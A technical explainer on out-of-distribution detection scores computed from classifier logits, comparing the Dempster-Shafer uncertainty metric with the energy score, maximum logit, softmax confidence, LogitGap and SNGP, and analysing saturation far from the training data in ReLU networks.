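Calling the exp(z_k) values evidence is problematic because cross-entropy training does not determine their sum over the classes. Adding a constant to every logit changes this sum but not the softmax. In the table, the logits (−7, −9, −10), (3, 1, 0) and (13, 11, 10) all give a loss of 0.17 if the correct class is "cat", but u ranges from 0.9996 to 0.000006. Adding a suitable constant can produce any value of u between 0 and 1 without changing the training loss.

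Two years before the SNGP paper, Malinin and Gales (2018) discussed a closely related construction in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*. They set α_k = exp(z_k), without adding 1, so that the softmax probabilities are exactly the expected probabilities of the Dirichlet distribution. The sum of the α_k controls how concentrated the distribution is. They called this sum "degenerate under standard cross-entropy training" and concluded that the loss has to change for the sum to be meaningful. Their objection applies equally to both uses of the sum of exponentials that Gawlikowski and colleagues list: as the concentration of a Dirichlet distribution and as evidence to compare with a constant.

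The labels do not set the common level of the logits in a real network, though that level is not completely arbitrary. The derivative of the loss with respect to z_k is p_k − 1 for the correct class and p_k for the others. These derivatives sum to zero, so plain gradient descent never moves the average of the last layer's weight vectors from its random starting value. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, pulls this average towards zero. Training also shapes the gaps between the logits, and large gaps around a fixed average make the sum of exponentials large. The metric therefore reflects these gaps, but the sum is not a number of observations.

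Training for longer on the same examples tends to widen the gaps between logits. If the logits grow from (3, 1, 0) to (6, 2, 0), the supposed evidence rises from 24 to 412, whereas a count of examples would stay the same.

Second, suppose a network has only two classes, cat and dog, and they are equally common among training examples of a certain kind. Cross-entropy on these examples is lowest when the two logits are equal, whatever their value. Logits of (0, 0) therefore fit as well as (8, 8), whether there are ten examples or ten thousand. With real counts, u would be 2/12 = 0.17 for ten examples and 0.0002 for ten thousand. With logits of (0, 0), the metric is 1/2 in both cases, and it is also 1/2 for an input with no evidence whose logits happen to be zero. The metric can thus fail to distinguish split evidence from no evidence, even though this distinction is the main attraction of Dempster-Shafer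 theory.

So the metric is better understood as a score for ranking inputs than as a mass of ignorance. How well it ranks them has to be tested empirically and can't be inferred from its name.

### Dempster's rule inside an ordinary classifier

In *Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Denœux (2018) established a more rigorous link between logits and evidence by proving that classifiers ending in a logistic or softmax function can be viewed as combining pieces of evidence by Dempster's rule. This holds for existing classifiers without special training.

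The two-class case shows how it works. A piece of evidence that supports one class with strength s puts mass s on that class and 1 − s on Θ. Its weight is w = −ln(1 − s). When Dempster's rule combines two pieces of evidence for the same class, it multiplies their masses on Θ, so their weights add up. A logit is also a sum, with one term for each hidden feature. Denœux treats each feature φ_j as a piece of evidence with weight

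w_j = β_j φ_j + α_j,

where β_j is the classifier's weight for the feature and the α_j are shares of the constant term. (These α_j are unrelated to the Dirichlet parameters.) A positive w_j supports class 1, and a negative w_j supports class 2 with weight |w_j|.

Let w⁺ be the total weight for class 1 and w⁻ the total for class 2. After combining everything, the plausibilities of the two classes, rescaled to sum to 1, give class 1 the probability

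1 / (1 + exp(w⁻ − w⁺)).

The logit is the sum of all the w_j, which equals w⁺ − w⁻, so this is the output of logistic regression. With more than two classes, a negative weight counts as evidence for all classes except one, and the rescaled plausibilities equal the softmax probabilities. Unlike subjective logic, this construction can put mass on a set such as {cat, dog}.

The probability depends only on the difference between w⁺ and w⁻, but the mass on Θ depends on both. For two classes, Denœux's expression simplifies to

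m(Θ) = 1 / (exp(w⁺) + exp(w⁻) − 1).

| w⁺ | w⁻ | Logit | Probability of class 1 | Conflict | m(Θ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.135 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.006 |

The first two rows cover the cases of no evidence and evenly split evidence. m(Θ) distinguishes them, but a score computed from the logit alone cannot, because the logit is 0 in both.

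The formula for m(Θ) closely resembles the Dempster-Shafer metric. It can be rewritten as 1 / (1 + E), where E is the sum of exp(w) − 1 over the two classes. This is the subjective-logic formula with exp(w) − 1 as the evidence and a prior weight of 1 in place of K. It also holds for more than two classes if there is no evidence against any class. Dempster-Shafer theory therefore does use exponentials, but it applies them to the total weight of evidence for each class. The metric applies them to the logit, where evidence for and against the class has already cancelled.

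Training also leaves Denœux's ignorance mass m(Θ) undetermined. It fixes the sum of the α_j but not how to divide it among the features, and different divisions give different values of m(Θ). With three or more classes, adding the same vector to every class's weights also leaves the probabilities unchanged. Denœux resolves this with the principle of least commitment, which is to choose the least informative masses that fit. In practice, he chooses the parameters that minimize the sum of the squared weights of evidence over the training set. This is done partly by subtracting the average across classes from the last layer's weights and constants, so adding 10 to every logit has no effect on m(Θ), whereas it lowers u from 0.112 to 0.000006. Calculating m(Θ) this way requires the last layer's weights and the average of each hidden feature over the training set, while u requires only the logits.

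The construction also assumes that the features are independent pieces of evidence. Hidden units in the same network often respond to the same pattern. When they do, Dempster's rule counts that pattern several times and underestimates the ignorance.

Denœux illustrated the method with data on heart attacks in 462 South African men, using only age and LDL cholesterol. Age above about 50 and LDL above about 6.9 counted as evidence for a heart attack. Ignorance was high for men close to both cut-offs, and conflict was high for young men with high LDL. Logistic regression gives both groups a probability near 0.5. Choosing the more plausible class for every man gave an error rate of 31.4%. A more cautious rule, which assigns a class only if the belief in it exceeds the plausibility of the other, left 42.2% of the men unclassified and misclassified 12.0%. Guessing at random for the unclassified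 men would have raised the total error to 33.1%, only slightly above 31.4%, so the men left unclassified were mostly those for whom the classifier was little better than chance.

This tests how well the masses identify ambiguous in-distribution patients, not how well they detect OOD inputs. This kind of ignorance is poorly suited to OOD detection. The weight of age grows linearly on either side of the cut-off, so m(Θ) keeps falling towards zero as age increases past 64, even though nobody in the sample was older than that.

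## How does the metric relate to the energy score, the maximum logit and softmax confidence?

The Dempster-Shafer metric puts inputs in exactly the same order as the energy score, a better-known detector from the same year. Both depend on the logits only through their log-sum-exp, LSE = log Σ_k exp(z_k). Since Σ_k exp(z_k) = exp(LSE), the metric becomes

u = K / (K + exp(LSE)).

The energy score is E = −LSE. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed it as an OOD detector. (Theirs is a different group from the one that introduced SNGP.) Their general form includes a temperature T,

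E_T = −T log Σ_k exp(z_k / T),

and T = 1 gives −LSE. High energy marks an input as unfamiliar, but they threshold −E, so that familiar inputs get the higher scores.

### Identical rankings

The number of classes K is fixed for a given classifier, so u depends on the input only through LSE and falls strictly as LSE rises. Dividing the numerator and denominator by K gives

u = 1 / (1 + exp(−(E + log K))),

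which is the logistic function applied to E + log K. In other words, the metric is the energy score squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. The toy input with logits (3, 1, 0) has an LSE of 3.17, an energy of −3.17 and a u of 0.112.

Since u is an increasing function of E, the two scores have the same AUROC, AUPR and FPR@95. A threshold of λ on u corresponds to an energy threshold of log(λ/(1 − λ)) − log K, which is −1.95 for three classes and λ = 0.3. A benchmark that lists both scores tests the same detector twice. Any published result for the energy score at T = 1 also applies to the Dempster-Shafer metric on that network.

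A related correspondence holds for networks trained to output evidence, where u = K/S and S is the sum of the Dirichlet parameters. Shen, Ryu and colleagues point out in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) that −log S plays the role of the energy. They conclude that such networks are better understood as energy-based OOD detectors than as a way to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

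### When the rankings differ

The equivalence requires both scores to use the same temperature. At T = 1, an input with logits (4, 0, 0) has energy −4.04 and one with logits (3, 3, 3) has energy −4.10, so the first is rated slightly more uncertain. At T = 0.5, the energies are −4.00 and −3.55, and the order reverses. Dividing the logits by T before computing u restores the equivalence.

Averaging over an ensemble can also make u and the energy score rank inputs differently. Suppose two three-class networks give one input LSE values of 0 and 10, and another input values of 4 and 4. The average energies are −5 and −4, so the second input ranks as more uncertain, but the average values of u are 0.375 and 0.052, which reverses the order. A single network with LSE near zero raises the average of u a lot, while in the average energy the other network's high LSE offsets it.

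Rounding is the third exception. The extended SNGP paper uses 1 − u as a confidence score, and confident inputs can tie because their scores round to 1. In half precision (16 bits), this happens when u is below about 0.00024, which with ten classes means an LSE above about 10.6. In single precision (32 bits), the LSE threshold is about 19.6. Storing LSE itself avoids these ties.

### Softmax confidence is a difference between two logit scores

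Softmax confidence divides the largest exponential, exp(max z), by the sum of all of them, exp(LSE). Taking logarithms gives

log MSP = max z − LSE = max z + E.

For the toy input, this is 3 − 3.17 = −0.17, and exp(−0.17) is the familiar 0.844.

Liu, Owens and colleagues use this identity to argue against softmax confidence. Familiar inputs tend to have a higher maximum logit and a lower energy, so adding the two cancels part of the signal. In their example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN image softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. The corresponding values of u are 0.00014 and 0.008.

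The identity shows that softmax confidence removes whatever the maximum logit and LSE have in common, but neither the identity nor one pair of images establishes that the remainder is worse for detecting OOD inputs. The remainder measures how much the other classes contribute to the sum, which could also be informative.

Raising any logit raises LSE and lowers u, but raising a logit other than the largest also lowers softmax confidence. If the toy network's "dog" logit rises from 1 to 3, the logits become (3, 3, 0) and softmax confidence drops from 0.844 to 0.488, because "cat" and "dog" are now tied. Yet u also drops, from 0.112 to 0.068, which means less uncertainty. This fits the earlier finding that the energy score is worse than softmax confidence at catching misclassified CIFAR-10 images.

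### Why the maximum logit and the energy score usually agree

The maximum logit is max z, used directly as a confidence score. LSE can't be smaller than max z, because the sum of exponentials includes exp(max z). It can't be larger than max z + log K, because none of the K exponentials exceeds exp(max z). Therefore

max z ≤ LSE ≤ max z + log K.

The upper bound is reached when all logits are equal. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guarrera, Jin and colleagues, 2021) extends the bound to any temperature T by replacing log K with T log K, and uses it to explain why the two scores behave alike. The extended bound also shows that the negative energy approaches the maximum logit as T approaches zero.

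The bound is loose, since log K is 2.3 for 10 classes and 6.9 for 1,000. The difference between LSE and max z is exactly −log MSP, which is only 0.11 at a softmax confidence of 0.9 and 0.69 at 0.5. The two scores can rank a pair of inputs differently only if the inputs' maximum logits differ by less than their values of −log MSP do. This is rare when the network is confident about most inputs. The rankings do differ for the logits (4, 0, 0) and (3, 3, 3), since the first has the higher maximum logit and the second has a slightly higher LSE. There is more room for disagreement with many classes, because hundreds of small exponentials can add up.

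The typical range of each score differs between classes. Guarrera and colleagues plotted the largest logits of a CIFAR-10 network separately for each predicted class and found that the distributions differed. A single threshold therefore produces more false alarms for some classes than for others, and the overall false alarm rate changes with the mix of classes. They propose a separate threshold for each predicted class. The energy score and the Dempster-Shafer metric remain equivalent with these thresholds.

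### What softmax discards

The logits (10, 2, 1) and (0, −8, −9) differ by a constant shift of −10, which leaves the softmax unchanged.

| Score | (10, 2, 1) | (0, −8, −9) | Changes with the shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster-Shafer metric | 0.00014 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Energy score | −10.0005 | −0.0005 | Yes |
| Maximum logit | 10 | 0 | Yes |
| Softmax confidence | 0.9995 | 0.9995 | No |
| Margin (largest minus second-largest logit) | 8 | 8 | No |
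| LogitGap | 8.5 | 8.5 | No |

Softmax discards only the logits' common level. Since log p_k = z_k − LSE, the probabilities and LSE together determine every logit. The maximum or average logit could replace LSE for this purpose, because either one also fixes the level once the probabilities are known.

The metric carries no information when it is computed from log-probabilities, which some classifiers output and people can mistake for logits. The exponentials of log-probabilities always sum to 1, so the energy is 0 and u is K/(K + 1) for every input.

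Sensitivity to the level of the logits helps only if that level differs between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If the level varies for unrelated reasons, such as image brightness, it adds noise to the score.

### LogitGap and logit uncertainty

LogitGap ignores the level and averages the gaps between the largest logit and all the others. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define it as

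LogitGap = (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{j=2}^{K} (z′_1 − z′_j),

where z′_1 is the largest logit, z′_2 the second largest and so on. A larger value means more confidence. The formula simplifies to K/(K − 1) times the difference between the maximum logit and the average logit.

The motivation came from CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with text descriptions of the classes. Liang and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as the familiar data and photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist as the OOD data. The average logits were similar for both, but familiar images had a higher maximum logit and lower other logits. Discarding the average therefore loses little information in this case. The energy score also treats high runner-up logits as a sign of familiarity, even though here they were higher for the OOD images.

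A second version uses only the N largest logits, because the logits of very unlikely classes overlapped heavily between familiar and OOD images. Liang and colleagues choose N without real OOD data. They take at most 100 familiar images and simulate outliers by interpolating between the images' features and adding noise.

Softmax preserves the gaps between logits, since z_j − z_k = log p_j − log p_k. LogitGap could therefore be computed from the full list of probabilities, given enough numerical precision. Although LogitGap is presented as preserving information that softmax loses, the loss occurs when softmax confidence keeps only the largest probability.

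They also prove that LogitGap's false positive rate is no higher than that of softmax confidence if the softmax temperature T exceeds 2(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. An ordinary softmax has a temperature of 1, but for 1,000 classes the threshold is 1,998. At such high temperatures, the two scores rank inputs almost identically. Softmax confidence is 1 / Σ_k exp(−(max z − z_k)/T), and for large T the sum is approximately K − Σ_k (max z − z_k)/T, so softmax confidence rises with the total gap, just as LogitGap does. The theorem is therefore of little use for comparing the scores at a temperature of 1, which is the comparison that matters in practice.

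The same approximation helps explain ODIN, an older detector that applies softmax at a high temperature. According to *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), follow-up studies attributed ODIN's success to the temperature moving the score back towards the logits, which led to the use of the maximum logit as a detector. A high temperature recovers the size of the gaps between logits, but no temperature recovers their common level, which the maximum logit also includes.

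Logit uncertainty, by Wu and Klabjan (2021), in *Logit-based Uncertainty Measure in Classification*, instead compares the whole logit vector with those of the training examples. The idea is that each class has a typical pattern. Dog images, for example, have higher "cat" logits than "truck" logits. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each class, collect the logit vectors of the correctly classified training examples and fit a Gaussian mixture to them, which is a density made of several bell-shaped components.
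2. For a new input, take the mixture of its predicted class and subtract the log density at the input's logits from the highest log density of that mixture.
3. Convert the result to a number between 0 and 1 with a logistic function, whose constants are set separately for each class. In their experiments, the 60th percentile of the class's scores maps to 0.2 and the 80th to 0.5.

Shifting all logits by the same amount changes logit uncertainty, but not always in the same direction as the Dempster-Shafer metric u. Suppose a single Gaussian centered on (10, 2, 1) describes the "cat" examples. The vectors (0, −8, −9) and (20, 12, 11) are equally far from the center, so they have the same logit uncertainty, but u is 0.75 for the first and 0.000000006 for the second. Unusually large logits therefore make an input look familiar under the Dempster-Shafer metric but unusual under logit uncertainty.

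Wu and Klabjan justify the Gaussian mixture with a theorem about networks with random weights and increasingly wide layers. The theorem does not show that a trained network's logits follow such a mixture, so the mixture is better seen as a flexible approximation. Unlike the other scores, the method also requires the training examples' logits.

### Can log-sum-exp be read as a density?

A density p(x) describes how common inputs like x are in the training data, so a low density would be a natural reason to flag an input. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, showed how to read one off any classifier. They define a joint density of inputs and labels as

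p(x, y) = exp(z_y(x)) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the total equal 1. Summing over the labels gives

p(x) = exp(LSE(x)) / Z, or log p(x) = LSE(x) − log Z.

Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels Z and gives the softmax probability of y. Z is practically impossible to compute for images, but it is the same for every input, so it does not affect the ranking. Under this interpretation, the Dempster-Shafer metric is u = K / (K + Z p(x)), which is higher for inputs with lower density. Recent work such as *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) still uses this construction.

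The objection to calling exp(z_k) evidence also applies here, because the cross-entropy loss does not determine the common level of the logits. Adding any function g(x) to all the logits leaves the loss unchanged but multiplies the supposed density by exp(g(x)), up to rescaling. Choosing g(x) = −2 LSE(x) turns LSE into −LSE and reverses the ranking, so an AUROC of 0.9 becomes 0.1. Burapacheep and Li (2024) likewise object in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* that standard classifiers estimate only the class probabilities, and that many detection scores have no rigorous interpretation as a likelihood.

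Liu, Owens and colleagues nevertheless describe the energy score as theoretically aligned with the density. They argue that cross-entropy training lowers the energy of the training data because it raises the correct class's logit, which dominates LSE. This is only partly true. A small gradient step on the logits of one example changes LSE in proportion to p_y − Σ_k p_k², where y is the correct class. For the toy input, this is 0.12 if the correct class is cat, but −0.68 if it is rabbit. Training raises LSE for examples the network already classifies well and can lower it for those it gets wrong. More importantly, a density has to be higher on the training data than elsewhere, and cross-entropy contains no term for other inputs.

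Grathwohl and colleagues add such a term. During training, they generate images by repeatedly changing an image to lower its energy, adding random noise at each step. They then raise the energy of the generated images and lower that of the real ones. The resulting network classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.8% for a standard one. Removing batch normalization, a layer that rescales the hidden features, accounted for most of the difference. Even with this training, the density separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN less well (AUROC 0.67) than the same network's softmax confidence did (0.89).

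Burapacheep and Li instead constrain the network by scaling each feature vector to length 1. They model each class as a cluster around one direction, with the same spread for every class. If the classes are equally common, the log-sum-exp of the logits then equals the log density up to a constant and a scale factor. This density describes the features, not the images, and is correct only if the features form such clusters.

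## Does the Dempster-Shafer metric avoid saturation in a ReLU network?

The Dempster-Shafer metric u usually saturates in a ReLU network. If the network is trained by gradient descent with weight decay, u tends to 0, its value for full certainty, along almost every ray leading away from the data. For some sets of weights, the metric does avoid saturation because it uses the logits, as Ulmer suggested it might, but ordinary training does not produce those weights. Avoiding saturation requires changing the network, for example by using an output layer whose logits shrink with distance from the training data.

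### Three possible limits

Far enough out on a ray, the logit of class k is αv_k + a_k, so the metric is

u = K / (K + Σ_k exp(αv_k + a_k)).

Softmax confidence depends on the gaps between the slopes v_k and tends to 1 whatever their signs. The limit of u depends on the sign of the largest slope, v_c:

- If v_c is positive, the sum of exponentials grows without bound and u tends to 0.
- If v_c is negative, every exponential shrinks to zero and u tends to 1.
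- If v_c is zero and the other slopes are negative, the sum tends to exp(a_c) and u tends to K / (K + exp(a_c)).

The table gives an example of each case with three classes and all constants a_k equal to zero.

| Slopes | Softmax confidence at α = 1 | Softmax confidence at α = 5 | u at α = 1 | u at α = 5 | Limit of u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, −1) | 0.705 | 0.993 | 0.223 | 0.00014 | 0 |
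| (0, −1, −2) | 0.665 | 0.993 | 0.666 | 0.749 | 0.75 |
| (−1, −2, −3) | 0.665 | 0.993 | 0.844 | 0.998 | 1 |

At α = 5, softmax confidence is the same in all three rows, while u ranges from almost 0 to almost 1. In the bottom row, the metric behaves as one would want, approaching full uncertainty while softmax approaches full certainty.

The energy score changes linearly with α in the top and bottom rows, so it never levels off there, but it ranks inputs exactly as u does. When the largest slope is positive, moving an input further out makes it look more familiar under both scores.

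In the cat, dog and rabbit network, the largest slope is positive in seven-eighths of all directions from the origin. In the remaining eighth, which includes the ray through (−2, −1), all three hidden units output 0 and u stays at 0.389. u does not tend to 1 in any direction.

### Which case training produces

Because the cross-entropy gradients sum to zero over the classes, only weight decay moves the average weight vector w̄ of the last layer. It multiplies w̄ by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. After t steps at a constant learning rate,

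w̄_t = (1 − ηλ)^t w̄_0.

The average constant b̄ shrinks in the same way if weight decay applies to the constants. Momentum, which adds a share of the previous steps to each new one, changes how fast the averages shrink but not where they end up. The average logit of an input is w̄·h + b̄, so it tends to zero for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

Begon and Geurts measured these averages in *Sample-free white-box out-of-distribution detection for deep learning*, using three kinds of image network trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The length of the average weight vector was between 0.0000007 and 0.000005, and the average constant was even smaller. The logit of the predicted class averaged between 10.2 and 13.5. Their weight decay was strong enough to shrink the starting average well below the measured values, so those values are probably mostly rounding error.

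Softmax confidence at a temperature of 1,000 ranks inputs almost exactly as the maximum logit does. At high temperatures, this confidence score behaves like LogitGap, which measures the difference between the maximum and the average logit. If the average is zero, that difference is the maximum logit itself, which would explain the similar rankings.

A zero average also has consequences for the Dempster-Shafer metric. They follow from a short derivation and not from a published theorem.

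The metric u cannot exceed 1/2. By Jensen's inequality, the average of exp(z_k) is at least the exponential of the average logit, which is exp(0) = 1. The sum of the exponentials is therefore at least K, so u is at most K/(K + K) = 1/2.

Far from the data, u tends to 0 in almost every direction because the largest logit slope is positive. The logits sum to zero at every point of the ray, so their slopes also sum to zero. The largest slope therefore cannot be negative, and it can be zero only if all the slopes are zero. The condition in Hein and colleagues' theorem rules out such ties for almost every input.

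The metric also saturates nearly as fast as softmax confidence. When the slopes sum to zero, v_c equals the average of the gaps v_c − v_k over all K classes, including the zero gap for class c itself. So v_c is at least (K − 1)/K times the gap to the runner-up, which sets how fast softmax confidence approaches 1. With ten classes, the largest logit grows at least 90% as fast as its lead over the runner-up.

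The toy network's logits do not average zero. Subtracting their mean from each logit makes them average zero without changing the softmax probabilities. The metric falls along the ray through (1, 2) both with and without this change.

| α | Softmax confidence | u, original logits | u, average logit subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.481 | 0.347 | 0.488 |
| 1 | 0.844 | 0.112 | 0.323 |
| 2 | 0.9959 | 0.0010 | 0.017 |
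| 3 | 0.99988 | 0.000007 | 0.0005 |
| 10 | 1 − 3 × 10^−15 | 4 × 10^−21 | 1 × 10^−14 |

### What the logits add when their average is zero

If the average logit is zero, the softmax probabilities determine the logits completely. Averaging the identity log p_k = z_k − LSE over the classes gives

LSE = −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k.

The metric u is then a function of the softmax probabilities alone, so softmax preserves all the information needed to compute it. Softmax confidence keeps only the largest probability and discards the rest.

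With two classes, the logits are z and −z, softmax confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−2|z|)), and u is 1/(1 + cosh z). Both scores depend only on |z|, so they rank inputs by uncertainty identically and have the same AUROC.

With three or more classes, u and softmax confidence can rank inputs differently. Probabilities of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.9, 0.099, 0.001) have the same softmax confidence, but u is 0.28 for the first and 0.12 for the second. The second input counts as more familiar because its third class is nearly ruled out. This may help on real images, but not far out on a ray, where every class but one has a probability near zero.

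### When the average logit is not zero

Without weight decay, the average weight vector w̄ stays at its starting value, which is usually random, so the average logit can fall along a ray. For u to tend to 1, however, the average slope must be further below zero than the largest slope is above the average. This becomes less likely during training, which tends to widen the gaps between classes without changing w̄. If the last layer starts at zero, w̄ stays at zero even without decay.

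Some training recipes apply weight decay to the weights but not to the constants. The average constant b̄ then keeps its starting value and adds the same amount to every logit of every input. This changes the upper limit of u from 1/2 to 1/(1 + exp(b̄)), but not the rankings or the far-away limits.

Adam, a widely used alternative to plain gradient descent, is a more serious exception. It divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so the steps no longer sum to zero over the classes. Adam's first step changes each weight by about the learning rate η, whatever the size of its gradient. If the gradients for one feature in a three-class network are −0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, the weights change by about +η, −η and −η, and their average moves by about −η/3. Begon and Geurts trained their CIFAR networks with gradient descent, so their measurements don't show how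 large this drift becomes. Averaging the last layer's weight vectors is an easy way to check.

A loss that acts on the energy also moves the average logit. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* tests networks fine-tuned with such a loss, which penalizes familiar images whose energy is above one margin and outlier images whose energy is below another. The test inputs were noise images multiplied by 10,000 and noise images moved 10,000 units in a random direction.

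For the networks trained on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 0.000 on both tests, so practically every far-away input looked more familiar than every real image. For Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, it was 0.616 and 0.185. On three of the five datasets, the tuned margin for outliers was lower than the margin for familiar images, so the loss did little to raise the outliers' energy. The outlier margin was higher for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but the AUROC was still zero. Training a network to give some outliers high energy did not stop its logits from growing on inputs farther from the training data.

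### Bounding the logits

Layer normalization rescales the features of each input to a fixed mean and spread. If it comes after the last hidden layer, it bounds the features and therefore the logits, so softmax confidence cannot get arbitrarily close to 1, nor u to 0. Batch normalization does not have this effect, because at test time it rescales features by fixed numbers computed from the training data.

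Even with a bound, a far input can look slightly more familiar than a near one. With layer normalization of its three hidden features, the toy network's softmax confidence on the ray through (1, 2) rises from 0.814 at α = 1 and levels off at 0.865, short of certainty. The Dempster-Shafer metric falls from 0.418 to 0.406, which also indicates slightly less uncertainty at the far input but not certainty.

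### How SNGP works

SNGP is designed so that the logits shrink far from the data. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* justifies this design with a worst-case argument. If nothing is known about the labels of unfamiliar inputs, and those labels may be as unfavorable to the classifier as possible, the best prediction gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. This is pessimistic, because a classifier trained to recognize trucks could sensibly give an unfamiliar pickup truck a probability above 1/K of being a truck.

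An output layer can respond to distance only if the hidden features preserve it. An ordinary network may give a bird the same hidden features as a cat, because training doesn't require it to distinguish them. This is called feature collapse, and no output layer can undo it.

SNGP uses spectral normalization to counter feature collapse in residual networks, where each block outputs its input plus a correction, x + g(x). If the distance between g(x) and g(y) is at most ρ times the distance between x and y, with ρ below 1, then n blocks multiply the distance between any two inputs by a factor between (1 − ρ)^n and (1 + ρ)^n, so distinct inputs keep distinct features. To limit ρ, SNGP estimates each weight matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, at every training step. If the norm exceeds a bound c, SNGP scales the matrix down so that its norm equals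 c.

The guarantee that the network preserves distance is weak in practice. With ρ = 0.95 and ten blocks, the lower bound on the scaling of distances is 0.05^10, or about 10^−13, so distances can still collapse almost completely. The image experiments also used c = 6, because smaller bounds on convolutional layers reduced accuracy, but the proof does not cover values above 1. The extended SNGP paper says that strictly preserving distance is impossible in a network that compresses its input, and probably undesirable, so spectral normalization is better seen as encouraging distance preservation than as guaranteeing it.

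SNGP then replaces the linear output layer with an approximate Gaussian process. An exact Gaussian process of the kind used here compares the new input with every training example x_i through the similarity

exp(−‖h(x) − h(x_i)‖² / 2),

where h(x) is the vector of hidden features. The similarity is 1 at distance 0, 0.61 at distance 1 and 0.011 at distance 3. The exact calculation has to invert a matrix with a row and a column for every training example, which is too slow for large datasets. SNGP approximates it with D random features, usually 1,024:

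φ_j(x) = √(2σ²/D) cos(ω_j·h(x) + c_j).

The vectors ω_j and constants c_j are random and stay fixed during training, and σ sets the scale. For two inputs x and x′, φ(x)·φ(x′) is approximately σ² times their similarity. The logit of class k is β_k·φ(x), and training adjusts the vectors β_k together with the hidden layers.

The last ingredient is a variance for each prediction. During the final pass through the training data, SNGP adds up the matrix

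Σ^−1 = τI + Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) φ(x_i)φ(x_i)ᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, τ is a constant and p_i is the predicted probability for training example i. (With many classes, SNGP uses the largest probability and one shared matrix.) The variance of a new prediction is v(x) = φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x). It is small where many training examples have similar features and large where few do. Examples with p_i close to 0 or 1 count for little, because p_i(1 − p_i) is then small.

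SNGP divides the logits by √(1 + πv/8) before the softmax, which works like a separate temperature for each input. For logits of (3, 1, 0) and a variance v of 10, softmax confidence drops from 0.844 to 0.600. If the Dempster-Shafer uncertainty u is also computed from the divided logits, it rises from 0.112 to 0.318.

### Where SNGP's logits end up

Proposition 8 of the extended SNGP paper proves that the prediction becomes uniform or nearly uniform far from the data. It assumes that the hidden features preserve distance and that the similarities are exact. As an input moves away from the data, its similarity to every training example tends to 0. The logits are weighted sums of these similarities, so they also tend to 0, while the variance tends to its maximum. When all logits are 0, softmax gives each class a probability of 1/K, and u is 1/2.

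The limit of 1/2 may be the highest value that u can reach in SNGP. Its output layer has no constant terms, and its loss penalizes large β_k. If SNGP is trained with gradient descent, the average logit therefore shrinks to zero, as in an ordinary network, and u cannot exceed 1/2 when the average logit is zero. Suppose the logits are (6, 0, −6) at a training example and shrink in proportion to the similarity. Then u is 0.007 at distance 0, 0.07 at distance 1, 0.45 at distance 2 and 0.4996 at distance 3.

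The actual SNGP layer does not quite converge, because a finite sum of cosines keeps oscillating. With σ = 1 and 1,024 random features, the approximate similarity between two distant inputs typically has a magnitude of about 0.03, while the exact value is practically 0. In a one-dimensional regression test in the extended SNGP paper, the approximation followed the exact Gaussian process closely but showed periodic artifacts. The logits therefore fluctuate around zero, and u does not settle exactly at 1/2. But because cosines lie between −1 and 1, the logits stay bounded at any distance, so u cannot tend to 0.

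Spectral normalization is hardly needed in the limit of large distances, because a ReLU network's hidden features move ever further from those of the training data along any ray on which at least one feature keeps changing. It matters more at moderate distances. The extended SNGP paper illustrates this with two-dimensional data and a 12-layer network. With the Gaussian process layer alone, uncertainty depended strongly on the distance to the decision boundary. Adding spectral normalization made the uncertainty resemble that of an exact Gaussian process. Spectral normalization with a linear output layer left confidence high far from the data, as the ray argument implies for any ReLU network.

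### An extra class whose logit grows faster

The Dempster-Shafer metric saturates in a ReLU network. Because K = exp(log K), the metric u equals the softmax probability of an extra class whose logit is fixed at log K, and a logit that grows without bound eventually exceeds any constant.

PreLoad, the method that *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data* proposes, gives the extra class a logit that outgrows the others:

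z_{K+1} = Σ_j w_j h_j² + b, with every w_j positive.

Along a ray, the hidden features h_j and the ordinary logits grow at most linearly with α, but the extra logit grows with α². By one theorem, no original class can reach a probability of 1 in the limit, whatever the hidden layers are. By a second theorem, for ReLU networks, the extra class has the highest probability far enough along almost every ray.

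The second theorem requires that no two features have the same slope, but its proof only needs one feature that keeps growing. Any two units that are off violate the requirement, because both have a slope of zero.

Neither theorem gives the distance at which the extra class begins to dominate. Suppose the toy network gets an extra class with w_j = 0.1 for each feature and b = −3. On the ray through (1, 2), the probability of this class is 0.0034 at α = 1, 0.0005 at α = 2, 0.0008 at α = 3, 0.85 at α = 5 and nearly 1 at α = 10. The network becomes more certain of "cat" before the extra class dominates. On the ray through (−2, −1), where all the hidden units are off, the probability of the extra class stays at 0.01.

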